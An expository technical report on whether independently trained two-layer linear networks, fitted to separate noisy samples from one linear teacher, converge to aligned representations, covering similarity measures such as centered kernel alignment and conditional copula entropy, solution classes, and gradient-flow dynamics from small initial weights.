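# Do networks trained separately on fresh data from one distribution reach aligned solutions?

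## The question and the simplest network in which it can be answered

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the labels in a dataset. Repeating the training from a new random start gives different weights, and researchers have asked for more than a decade how much else differs. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starts. The copies had almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They shared a core set of similar features, but some rarer features in one copy had no counterpart in another.

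Two networks of the same design start from different small random weights, and each trains on its own dataset. Both datasets come from one distribution, a single source that produces examples at random with fixed probabilities. A run is one complete training of a network from its own random start on its own dataset. The question is what two runs should have in common at the end.

With plenty of data, we would expect two separately trained networks to give similar outputs on new inputs, since both estimate the same rule. It is much less obvious that their first-layer weights should agree. These weights form a matrix W1 that maps the input to the network's internal variables, called hidden units, with one row per unit. Two networks can produce identical outputs with very different W1 matrices, so any answer depends on which differences count.

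The answer affects how far a finding about one trained network applies to another. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, often use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that a person can name. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, different seeds shared only 30% of the features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found less disagreement between runs. Across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared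 still lay, as a group, in a region of the activity space that did reappear across runs.

The amount of data also affects how closely solutions match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (word fragments). For one design, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's with much less data, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that another run would find the same features.

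### What can differ between two runs

Two such runs differ because they have different random starts, sampled inputs, and label noise. Label noise is anything in a label that the rule does not determine, such as the effect of measurement error or an annotator's carelessness. Practical training adds further randomness, for instance in the order of the examples.

Much of the literature varies only the networks' initialization and keeps the data fixed. Li and colleagues trained all four of their networks on the same ImageNet photographs. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared networks that differed in their initial seeds, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) asked whether different random initializations lead to similar representations (similar hidden-unit activities for the same inputs). *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*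 (2026) surveys many reports of such similarity and warns that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the chosen measure. Experiments with a fixed dataset can show how much initialization matters, but not whether the features that the networks share reflect the distribution or the accidents of the one dataset they were all trained on.

Benchmark studies provide limited evidence on this question. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) redrew one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Resampling the data changed the test score most, and new initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. But the resampling changed the test examples as well as the training examples, and the limited size of the test set explained much of the data effect. This weakens the comparison as evidence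 about the trained networks themselves.

The effects of different sources of randomness do not simply add up. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) kept the dataset fixed and found that, with sufficiently long training, any single source was enough to produce the full spread in test accuracy. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports similar results for small language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that subtracting one source's effect from the total is a bad way to isolate the other's.

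*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) comes closer to the present question. It compares pairs of image networks whose runs differ in starting point, training subset, data order and augmentation (random alterations of the images). In an exploratory comparison at 25,000 images, every average discrepancy was smaller when the runs shared their training images than when they had independent ones. Separate data therefore seems to make runs differ more, but the experiment provides no formula for how much.

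*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) derives a formula for the alignment between two independently trained linear networks in terms of the noise and the sample size.

### The teacher and the network

The labels come from a fixed rule, which the literature calls the teacher:

y = w*·x + ε

Here x is an input of d numbers, w* is a list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The last term, ε, is the label noise. The entries of x are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d, so x has distribution N(0, I/d) and an expected squared length of one for any d. Both runs use the same w*, but each has its own inputs and noise. Advani and Saxe (2017) studied learning from this kind of noisy linear teacher in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization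 error in neural networks*, and Umar and Laio build on their analysis.

Two ratios describe the difficulty of the task. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the label noise:

SNR = σ_w² / σ_ε²

Under the chosen scaling, w*·x is a sum of d terms with variance σ_w²/d each, so its variance is σ_w². The SNR is therefore the ratio of the variance the rule contributes to the labels to the variance the noise contributes. At SNR = 5, the rule accounts for five sixths of the label variance and noise for the rest. The sample ratio, α = n/d, is the number of training examples n divided by the input dimension d.

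The network that has to learn the rule is a two-layer linear network, which computes W2 W1 x with no nonlinearity between the layers. W1 has k rows, one per hidden unit, and W2 combines the k hidden values into a single output. In Umar and Laio's main simulation, d is 200 and k is 100, which makes 20,100 weights. The product W2 W1 is a single row of 200 numbers, the same form as w*, so the network can represent the teacher exactly. Any failure to find the teacher must therefore come from the data or the training.

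Training uses gradient descent to reduce the mean squared difference between outputs and labels. Each step calculates how the error would change with each weight, then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Umar and Laio use every example at every step ("full-batch" training), so the order of the examples has no effect. Only the initial weights, the inputs and the label noise can make two runs differ.

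Gradient flow is what gradient descent becomes as the step size shrinks to zero: the jumps merge into a smooth path, which a differential equation describes. Let X be the data matrix, with one example per row, and let y now stand for the row of all n labels. The equations are

τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ (yX − W2W1XᵀX)

τ dW2/dt = (yX − W2W1XᵀX) W1ᵀ

where τ sets the time scale and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The same bracket appears in both lines. It measures how far the current errors still correlate with the inputs, and when it reaches zero the weights stop moving.

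Real training takes finite steps, so the smooth path only approximates it. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the accuracy of this approximation depends on the curvature of the error surface around the path. For a class of networks that includes linear ones, paths that start near zero have curvature that favors an accurate approximation. In their experiments on simple networks, reducing the step size often changed the trajectory only slightly.

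### Singular vectors and the interpolation threshold

A dataset's inputs rarely spread equally in all directions. The singular value decomposition makes this spread explicit by factoring the data matrix as X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, called right singular vectors or, in this report, input singular vectors. The diagonal matrix S holds a singular value for each of these directions, which measures how strongly the data extend along it. The columns of U are the corresponding perpendicular unit vectors in the space of examples.

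Suppose the two inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which both lie near the diagonal line through (1, 1). The squared lengths of their projections onto that line add up to 9. Along the perpendicular line, through (1, −1), the total is 1. These are the largest and smallest totals any direction can give, so the right singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the singular values are the square roots of the totals, 3 and 1.

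These singular values determine how much noise changes the solution. Suppose the teacher is w* = (1, 0), so the noiseless labels are 2 and 1. If noise adds 0.3 to both labels, the only weights that fit are (1.1, 0.1), a small error along the strong direction. If noise adds 0.3 to the first label and subtracts 0.3 from the second, the fitting weights are (1.3, −0.3). The noise is the same size in both cases, but the second error is three times as long because fitting divides the noise in each direction by that direction's singular value. A second dataset from the same source might contain the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular values are also 3 and 1, but its singular vectors are the coordinate axes, 45 degrees away from those of the first dataset, so noise would cause the largest errors along a different line.

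Very small singular values become a problem when the number of examples, n, is close to the number of dimensions, d. When n is below d, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, including the noise. When n is above d, an exact fit to noisy labels is generally impossible, and the best fit averages out some of the noise. The interpolation threshold is the sample size at which the network can only just fit its data exactly. For the linear network, this is n = d, or α = 1. The network's 20,100 weights don't change the threshold, because the output depends on them only through 200 adjustable numbers.

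Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the problem at this point with a simple example. Suppose that d − 1 examples already cover every direction except one. The next random example lies mostly in the directions already covered and has only a small component in the new one. The model has to use that component to fit the whole noisy label, so a small error in the label becomes a large error in the weights.

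In large dimensions, noise contributes about σ_ε² α/(1 − α) to the test error below the threshold at α = 1 and σ_ε²/(α − 1) above it. The contribution equals the noise variance at α = 0.5 and α = 2, but is nine times as large at 0.9 and ten times as large at 1.1. Both expressions diverge at the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same extreme sensitivity to noise there in its general account of deep learning. This sensitivity could make two runs disagree, because each fits noise that is absent from the other's data, and Umar and Laio's formula falls to zero at α = 1.

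### Why a linear network is worth the trouble

A network that collapses into a single row of numbers can produce the same outputs as linear regression, but it trains differently because its error depends on a product of weights.

The smallest example is a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights, a and b. If the input is 1 and the desired output is 1, the squared error is (1 − ab)². The error is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is one at their midpoint, a = b = 0. A convex surface, shaped like a bowl, cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this surface is non-convex. The error is also zero at a = 2, b = ½, and at every other pair whose product is 1. Larger linear networks have the same freedom in many more dimensions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses them for this reason to study how networks with identical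 outputs can differ internally.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training of linear networks exactly for certain starting conditions, and finds that these solutions closely approximate training from small random weights. Linear networks show long plateaus followed by sudden improvement, as nonlinear ones do in simulations. They also have no local minima with higher error than the best solution, so if two fully trained runs disagree, the cause is not that one of them got stuck. However, extra layers add nothing to what a linear network can express, and Saxe and colleagues expect such networks to do poorly on complex real-world problems. A result about linear networks is therefore at best a well-founded guess about a ReLU network or an image classifier.

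The linear case lets us separate the causes of differences between runs. Without label noise, and with at least d examples in general position, a fully trained run recovers w* exactly in the product W2W1, whichever inputs it was trained on. The initial weights then affect only how that product is factored into W2 and W1. With fewer than d examples, the sampled inputs also matter, because each dataset leaves different directions of input space unobserved. Training never changes W1 in those directions, which Advani and Saxe call a frozen subspace, so its random initial values remain there. Label noise makes the runs differ whether they have more or fewer than d examples. Above d, only more data per dimension or cleaner labels will bring them closer.

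## What it means for two solutions to be aligned

For a network with one hidden layer, there are four natural levels at which to compare two runs:

- the entries of W1, one by one;
- W1 up to a rotation of the hidden units, which means that some rotation or reflection R brings R W1 in one run close to W1 in the other;
- the geometry of the representation, meaning the distances between the hidden-activity vectors that a chosen set of inputs produces;
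- the input-output function.

Suppose a network with two inputs and two hidden units must output x₁, the first input. Network A copies x₁ into its first hidden unit, leaves the second at zero, and reads its output from the first. Network B does the same with the two units swapped. No position is nonzero in both first-layer weight matrices W1, but a reflection that exchanges the hidden units turns one matrix into the other.

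Network C also copies x₁ into its first unit, but it puts 5x₂ into the second, which the output ignores. C computes the same function as A, but its geometry is different. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical hidden activity in A but are a distance of 5 apart in C, where the nearest neighbor of (0, 0) is instead (1, 0). Network D has the same W1 as A and the opposite sign in W2, so its representation is identical to A's and its output is always the negative of A's.

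Agreement up to rotation and agreement in geometry are harder to tell apart. A rotation preserves all distances, so two W1 matrices that match up to rotation give the same geometry for any inputs. Matching geometry implies that the matrices match up to rotation only if the inputs cover every direction. If we tested A and C on inputs with x₂ = 0, their hidden geometries would match exactly, and we would miss the difference in their weights. A dataset with fewer examples than dimensions always leaves some directions untested.

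### The arbitrary hidden direction

In Umar and Laio's analysis the trained first layer has the form

W1 = r z Vᵀ

which they take from Advani and Saxe. V holds the input singular vectors, z is a row of d numbers, one for each singular vector, and r is a column of k numbers with total length one. The product zVᵀ is a single direction in input space. Call it m. Every row of W1 is a multiple of m, so all the hidden units respond to the same input-side direction, and r says how strongly, and with which sign, each unit carries it.

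The second layer has the form W2 = u rᵀ, where u is a number, so the network's output is W2W1x = u (rᵀr)(m·x) = u (m·x). This doesn't depend on r, so no choice of r does better on the task than another. Two runs with different random starts will generally end with different r.

This spoils the most obvious comparison. The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and we can apply it to matrices by treating each as one long list of numbers. For runs a and b it factors into

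cos(W1ᵃ, W1ᵇ) = (r_a · r_b) × cos(m_a, m_b)

With 100 hidden units, each entry of r is about 0.1 in size. The dot product r_a·r_b is a sum of 100 products of about 0.01 each, with random signs, so it is typically about 0.1 in size. Multiplying by it reduces an input-side cosine of 0.83, which indicates strong agreement, to about 0.08, and the result is as likely to be negative as positive. With 10,000 hidden units, the result would be about 0.008, even with the same input-side cosine.

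Comparing W1ᵀW1 removes the problem. Since rᵀr = 1, this d-by-d matrix equals mᵀm, which doesn't depend on r. The cosine between two such matrices is the square of the input-side cosine, so 0.83 becomes 0.69, and values on the two scales aren't directly comparable. Another method is to rotate the hidden units of one run to best match those of the other before taking the cosine, which gives 0.83. Both methods lose the sign of m, because r m and (−r)(−m) are the same matrix.

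The network's output is u (m·x), so the direction m determines its function up to a scale factor. If we fix the signs so that u is positive in both runs, the cosine ρ between m_a and m_b measures the two networks' agreement both in their hidden representations, up to rotation, and in their outputs. On new inputs with independent Gaussian entries, ρ is the correlation between those outputs. With several outputs or a nonlinearity, the two kinds of agreement must again be measured separately.

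In nonlinear networks, rotating the hidden units generally changes the function. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, so applying it to a mixture of two units' inputs generally doesn't give the same mixture of their outputs. We can still permute ReLU units without changing the function, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Permuting the units leaves W1ᵀW1 unchanged, but rescaling their weights generally doesn't. Comparing nonlinear networks up to rotation is useful nonetheless. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports experiments on deep networks trained from different initializations. Their hidden activations and weight covariances become more alike, up to rotations, as the layers get wider.

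### Which solutions fix the representation

The form r z Vᵀ describes where training is supposed to end, but a two-layer linear network has many other solutions that fit the data equally well. Take any invertible k-by-k matrix Q and make the replacements

W2 → W2 Q⁻¹,  W1 → Q W1

The product W2W1 doesn't change, so neither does the output. The distances between hidden activities also stay the same if Q is a rotation, but they generally change if Q stretches some hidden directions and shrinks others.

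These transformations preserve the rank of W1 (its number of independent rows), so they cannot reach every solution. For example, none of them can turn network A, which responds to one input direction, into network C, which responds to two. Braun and colleagues describe all the solutions by sorting the input directions into three groups: those that matter for the output, those that occur in the training data but are irrelevant to the output, and those that never occur in the training data. They distinguish four classes of solution by how much freedom each leaves.

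General linear solutions are all the pairs W1, W2 that reach the minimum training error. Such a pair can map input directions that the training data don't cover to any output. Least-squares solutions are the pairs whose product W2W1 is the minimum-norm solution, meaning it has the smallest norm of all the products that reach this error. They therefore all compute the same function, even on new inputs, but they can divide the computation between the two layers differently.

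A least-squares solution can even mix irrelevant input into a hidden unit used to compute the answer. Suppose the first hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, the second computes x₂, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The result is x₁, as required, but the hidden activities also vary with x₂. Because irrelevant terms can cancel in the output, the hidden activities can form almost any pattern. For a small task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a solution whose hidden activities form a picture of an elephant when plotted as points.

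The other two classes penalize the individual layers. Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest possible sum of squared weights, ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖², among solutions that fit the data. Suppose the network has a single output, and the row w that W2W1 has to equal has length 4. The first layer can carry the direction of w with strength a and the second can multiply the result by b, provided that ab = 4. The sum is 16 + 1 = 17 when a = 4 and b = 1, or the reverse, and reaches its minimum of 8 when a = b = 2. Any weight that W1 gives to another input direction adds to the sum without improving the fit. This determines W1 except for the unit vector r, and the result is exactly the rank-one form above. Gradient descent from small random weights ends close to this class.

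Minimum representation-norm solutions instead minimize ‖W1Xᵀ‖² + ‖W2‖², the squared hidden activities on the training inputs plus the squared second-layer weights. Their hidden activities for those inputs can also differ only by a rotation or reflection. With several outputs, minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm solutions generally have different geometries. In the hierarchy task, the distances between hidden activities reflected only the hierarchy in the minimum representation-norm solution, but also reflected the similarities between the input vectors in the minimum weight-norm solution. With one output, the hidden activities are proportional to the output in both classes, so the geometries differ only in scale.

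When there are fewer examples than dimensions, two minimum representation-norm solutions can represent their training inputs identically but new inputs quite differently. Weights in directions that the training data never cover add nothing to ‖W1Xᵀ‖², so these solutions can have any weights there. Only minimum weight-norm solutions must have zero weights in those directions. This affects the comparison of separate runs because Umar and Laio measure similarity on test inputs that neither network has seen.

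Braun and colleagues also tried two standard comparison methods while moving at random through each class. Linear predictivity measures how well a linear regression can predict one network's hidden activities from another's. The score depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions predicted the others well, because they carry extra input information, but the minimum-norm solutions predicted least-squares solutions poorly. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates two tables of similarities between inputs, gave steady scores for the minimum-norm classes, but its scores varied unpredictably whenever one of the networks was a least-squares solution. A low score between two networks may therefore mean that their tasks differ, or only that at least one of them has not reached a minimum-norm solution.

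### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Many representations can support the same function, so Braun and colleagues looked for a practical advantage that could explain why networks would converge on one of them. They found an advantage in robustness to noise in the weights, but not in robustness to noise in the inputs.

Adding independent random noise with variance σ_x² to each entry of every input of a trained network increases the error by (σ_x²/2)‖W2W1‖² on average, where the error is half the squared error. This increase depends only on the product W2W1, which is the same for all least-squares solutions. They therefore tie for the smallest error, and the elephant solution is as robust to input noise as any other. Error on a second dataset can't distinguish these solutions either, because it also depends only on the product.

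The network multiplies noise in W2 by the hidden activities, so larger activities increase the resulting error. Noise in W1 passes through W2, so larger second-layer weights increase its effect. With suitably scaled noise variances, the added error is, up to an additive constant, proportional to ‖W1Xᵀ‖² + ‖W2‖², the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm class. Robustness to parameter noise therefore fixes the geometry for the training inputs, but it doesn't constrain the unobserved directions, because W1 enters the formula only through W1Xᵀ.

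Input noise and parameter noise differ from the label noise in the teacher's rule, which changes the training data and therefore which function fits them. Input and parameter noise disturb a network after training, and the results above show which of many equally good solutions tolerates the disturbance best.

The same pattern appeared in ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, from eight random starts, and then modified each one in four ways without changing its outputs on the training data. They rescaled units, duplicated units, added units that the output ignores, or added weights in input directions that the training images never use. Input noise harmed only the networks with weights in unused directions. Parameter noise harmed the other three kinds, but it harmed those with duplicated units less because the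 noise in the copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, all versions had the same test error. Braun and colleagues constructed these versions by hand, so they show which solutions are possible, not which ones training produces. The networks they started from, which were trained from small initial weights, had representations that reflected the task.

### Cosine and centered kernel alignment

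Choosing a measure of similarity means choosing which differences to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* gives two arguments against ignoring every invertible linear transformation Q of the hidden units, even though none of them has to affect the output. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are test examples, a measure that ignores all such transformations gives the same score to every representation of full rank. Second, stretching a representation affects training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most.

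Rotations are different because Gaussian initial weights have no preferred direction in the space of hidden units, so a fixed rotation of the hidden activities does not change the probabilities of the possible training paths. The same work therefore recommends ignoring only rotations, reflections and changes in overall scale.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a measure with these properties. For each network, we subtract each hidden unit's mean activity over the test inputs, then tabulate the inner product of the activity vectors for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. With many test inputs, the CKA in the rank-one network is ρ², so input-side directions with a cosine of 0.83 give a CKA of about 0.69.

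Wide layers can inflate the CKA score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two unrelated representations of width d, tested on n inputs, have an expected CKA of order d/n rather than zero. This chance level is substantial when a layer has as many units as there are test inputs. They estimate it by repeatedly shuffling the inputs of one network, so that the two networks' activities are no longer paired by input, and recomputing the score. They count a score as zero unless it exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores.

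### From distance ranks to conditional copula entropy

Umar and Laio call two representations aligned if knowing which inputs are neighbors in one makes it possible to predict which are neighbors in the other. They measure this with the conditional copula entropy (CCE), which builds on the Information Imbalance from *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021).

To estimate the CCE from network A to network B, we pass the same N test inputs through both. For each input, we find its nearest neighbor in A's hidden space. We then find that neighbor's rank in B, which is 1 if it is also the nearest there, 2 if one other input is nearer, and so on up to N − 1. If the two representations agree, low ranks are the most common, whereas all ranks are equally common if the representations are unrelated.

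The Information Imbalance is the average of these ranks multiplied by 2/N, so it is about one for unrelated representations and close to zero for equivalent ones. The CCE uses the whole distribution of ranks. We sort them into M equal bins, with M close to √N, and calculate

CCE(A → B) ≈ log M + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ranks in bin i. The second term is minus the entropy, a measure of how evenly the ranks spread over the bins. With four bins and shares of a quarter each, the two terms cancel and the CCE is zero. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45. The word "copula" refers to the use of ranks: dividing a rank by N gives a number between 0 and 1 that says how large a distance is relative to all the others, whatever units the distances have.

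CCE can depend on the direction of comparison. Suppose A represents each input by x₁ and x₂, and B by x₁ alone. Neighbors in A are always close in B, but neighbors in B may be far apart in A because their x₂ values differ. The CCE from A to B is then larger than the CCE from B to A, which is evidence that A contains more information. CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot show this.

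For two rank-one networks there is an exact formula. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, derived it for two projections of a Gaussian vector, and the rank-one network reduces to that case because r has no effect on distances. Two inputs x and x′ differ by m_a·(x − x′) in network A and by m_b·(x − x′) in network B. These two differences are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Now suppose that x and x′ are extremely close in A, so the first difference is practically zero. The second is still Gaussian with mean zero, but knowing the first has reduced its variance by the factor 1 − ρ². The CCE is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between this narrower Gaussian and the original one:

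CCE = ½[(1 − ρ²) − 1 − log(1 − ρ²)] = −½ log(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ²

Converting differences to distances by taking absolute values, and then ranking the distances, does not change the divergence. The formula is the same in both directions and gives the same value for ρ and −ρ, so two networks with exactly opposite outputs, like A and D above, count as perfectly aligned.

| Input-side cosine ρ | Typical size of raw W1 cosine, 100 units | CKA | Typical distance in B between neighbors in A, relative to random pairs | CCE |
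|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The CCE grows without limit as ρ approaches one, but it changes very little near zero, where it is approximately ρ⁴/4. At ρ = 0.3, inputs that are neighbors in A are only 5% closer in B than random pairs are, so neighbor ranks contain almost no information. Umar and Laio use 10,000 test inputs, hence about 100 bins, and random unevenness in the histogram inflates the estimate. By a standard approximation, it adds about 99/20,000, or 0.005, which is more than twice the true value at ρ = 0.3. A measured CCE near zero therefore rules out strong alignment but is compatible with a modest correlation between the input-side directions.

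### Why use neighbor ranks, and what they leave out

Umar and Laio prefer the CCE for several reasons. In nonlinear networks, representations can lie on strongly curved surfaces, while CKA and the related method SVCCA measure correspondences that a linear transformation can express. CKA's chance level also grows with width. The CCE can detect that one representation is more informative than another. Unlike the Information Imbalance, it also has an exact formula in the linear network, which allows a direct check of theory against simulation.

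The case against CKA is weaker for the linear network than elsewhere. The network's representation has only one dimension, regardless of the number of hidden units, so the chance level is negligible with 10,000 test inputs. There is also no curvature. In that setting, ρ itself is the clearest measure, and the CCE is useful mainly because researchers can also apply it to ReLU networks and image classifiers, where no ρ exists. Curvature is also less of a problem for versions of CKA that replace the inner product with a nonlinear measure of similarity, although *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that these gave similar results to the linear version in most experiments.

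Neighbor ranks leave out much of the global geometry. Suppose one representation places all inputs along a line, and a second cuts that line into ten pieces and scatters them. Almost every input keeps its nearest neighbor, so the CCE is high in both directions, even though the large-scale arrangement is lost. Ranks also don't measure how far apart neighbors are.

This limitation shows up in comparisons of real models. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Similarity by linear CKA rose with the language model's capability, but correcting for chance reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that counts shared nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after the correction. As the language models became more capable, their nearest neighbors matched those of the vision models more closely, but their distances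 between inputs did not. Umar and Laio cite this result in support of a local measure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting neighbors is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models share. This agreement also survived the correction for chance and generally grew with capability. It weakened when the lengths of the shared links had to match, and agreement on neighbors weakened when their distances had to match. However, the strictest setting gives almost no credit to a link whose length differs by 1%, and few separately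 trained networks could pass such a test. The gradual decline at milder settings is better evidence that models share relations more than distances.

Both studies show how much the choice of measure matters, but they compare models with different designs and training data, so they don't establish how closely two runs of one design should match. In the rank-one linear network, ρ determines both the neighbor ranks and the distances, so the choice of measure affects only the scale of the answer. In a ReLU network, a high CCE doesn't establish that the distances and large-scale arrangement also match between the two runs.

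## How a small random start selects the solution

Umar and Laio assume that each run ends with a first layer of the form W1 = r z Vᵀ, and cite earlier work on small starting weights to justify this assumption. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this form, so something in training has to select it.

We assume the starting weights are so small that shrinking them further would change nothing about the end of training except the unit vector r, the arbitrary hidden direction. The product W2W1 is then the minimum-norm solution, and every row of W1 is a multiple of it. This result holds in the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, but actual starting weights always have some definite size, so we also need to know how small they must be.

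### Growth from near zero

While both layers are tiny, the term W2W1XᵀX in the training equations is negligible next to yX. Let c stand for yX, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The equations become

τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ c

τ dW2/dt = c W1ᵀ

Take a single hidden unit. Let a be the component of its incoming weights along c, and b its outgoing weight. Then

τ da/dt = |c| b,  τ db/dt = |c| a

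The sum a + b grows by a factor of e in each interval of τ/|c|, and the difference a − b shrinks by the same factor. If a starts at 0.001 and b at 0.003, both are about 0.297 after five intervals. The unit's incoming weights perpendicular to c are still close to their starting values of around 0.001, so its response depends almost entirely on one direction in input space.

The sum a + b grows by the same factor in every unit, so the units keep the relative strengths they had at the start. The vector r is those strengths rescaled to length one, so it is as random as the initial weights. The signs in r don't affect the output, because a and b end up with the same sign within each unit and the unit's contribution is proportional to ab. Two runs on the same task therefore can't end up with opposite functions merely because their starts differed.

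The direction c comes from the data, but it generally differs from the direction of the final solution. For the earlier inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2), with the teacher w* = (1, 0) and no noise, the labels are 2 and 1, so c = 2·(2, 1) + 1·(1, 2) = (5, 4), which is 39 degrees away from the teacher. For the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1), c is (9, 0), which points in the same direction as the teacher. Runs on these two datasets therefore start learning in directions 39 degrees apart, although both end at (1, 0).

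### Balance between the layers

As the weights grow, the neglected term comes into play and W1 turns from c toward the solution. A conservation law keeps it close to rank one on the way. Multiplying out the full training equations shows that W1W1ᵀ and W2ᵀW2 change at exactly the same rate, so their difference

W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2

keeps its starting value throughout training. Researchers call the layers balanced when this difference is zero. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, explain what balance implies for a network with one output. W2 is then a single row, so W2ᵀW2 has rank one. W1W1ᵀ equals it and must also have rank one, and therefore so must W1. After a small start the difference isn't zero, but it stays as small as it was at the beginning while the weights themselves grow.

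Ji and Telgarsky's theorem concerns classification of separable data, where the weights grow without limit. Marion and Chizat (2024) prove the corresponding theorem for regression in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*. It covers linear networks of any depth with one output, and the layers need not start balanced. If the initial error is no higher than that of a network with all weights zero, and the initial gradient isn't zero, gradient flow converges to a minimum of the training error. During training, the sum of each layer's squared singular values, excluding the largest, never exceeds a bound that depends only on the initial weights.

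Suppose the initial weights in Umar and Laio's network have standard deviation 0.001 and the teacher's weights have standard deviation 1. The bound is then about 0.06. With plenty of clean data, the largest squared singular value of W1 ends near 14, so everything outside the rank-one part is less than half a percent of that value.

Marion and Chizat also determine the final size of the singular values, but only for data that cover every input direction and under a stricter condition on the start. In this example, that sufficient condition would require a standard deviation of about 0.00006, though the half-percent figure suggests that much larger starts already come close to the ideal form. When both layers are random, about half of all starts fail the requirement on the initial error because their error is slightly higher than the zero network's. The fraction is about half because reversing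 the sign of W2 reverses the sign of the leading change in error. Marion and Chizat meet the requirement by setting one layer to zero. The growth equations suggest that the starts that fail it also escape, since a + b grows unless it is exactly zero in every unit.

### The equations for u and z

Once W1 = r z Vᵀ and W2 = u rᵀ, training preserves this form, and we only need to follow u and the d entries of z. Advani and Saxe derived the reduced equations for linear networks of any depth, in work whose 2020 journal version has Sompolinsky as a third author. For two layers they are

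τ du/dt = Σ zᵢ (cᵢ − u λᵢ zᵢ)

τ dzᵢ/dt = u (cᵢ − u λᵢ zᵢ)

where λᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value of the data matrix and cᵢ is the component of c along the i-th input singular vector. With d = 200, the reduction replaces 20,100 weights by 201 variables, whatever the number of hidden units.

The component cᵢ mixes signal and noise: cᵢ = λᵢ wᵢ* + √λᵢ εᵢ, where wᵢ* is the teacher's component along the same singular vector and εᵢ is a noise variable with the variance of the label noise. Training stops when the bracket is zero, which happens at

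u zᵢ = wᵢ* + εᵢ/√λᵢ

for every direction with λᵢ above zero. Neither the initial weights nor r appears in this result. The noise term is the one that made some errors three times as long as others in the earlier two-input example, since √λᵢ is the singular value.

The point u = 0, z = 0 also satisfies the equations, but it is unstable, and the exponential growth described above moves u and z away from it. The equations keep u² − |z|² constant. With a small start, this difference is close to zero, so u and |z| both end at the square root of the length of W2W1, as in the minimum weight-norm solution.

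### Directions that the data never cover

With fewer examples than dimensions, some λᵢ and the corresponding cᵢ are zero, so those zᵢ stay at their starting values. This doesn't depend on the special form of W1, because every change to W1 is W2ᵀ multiplied by a combination of the training inputs.

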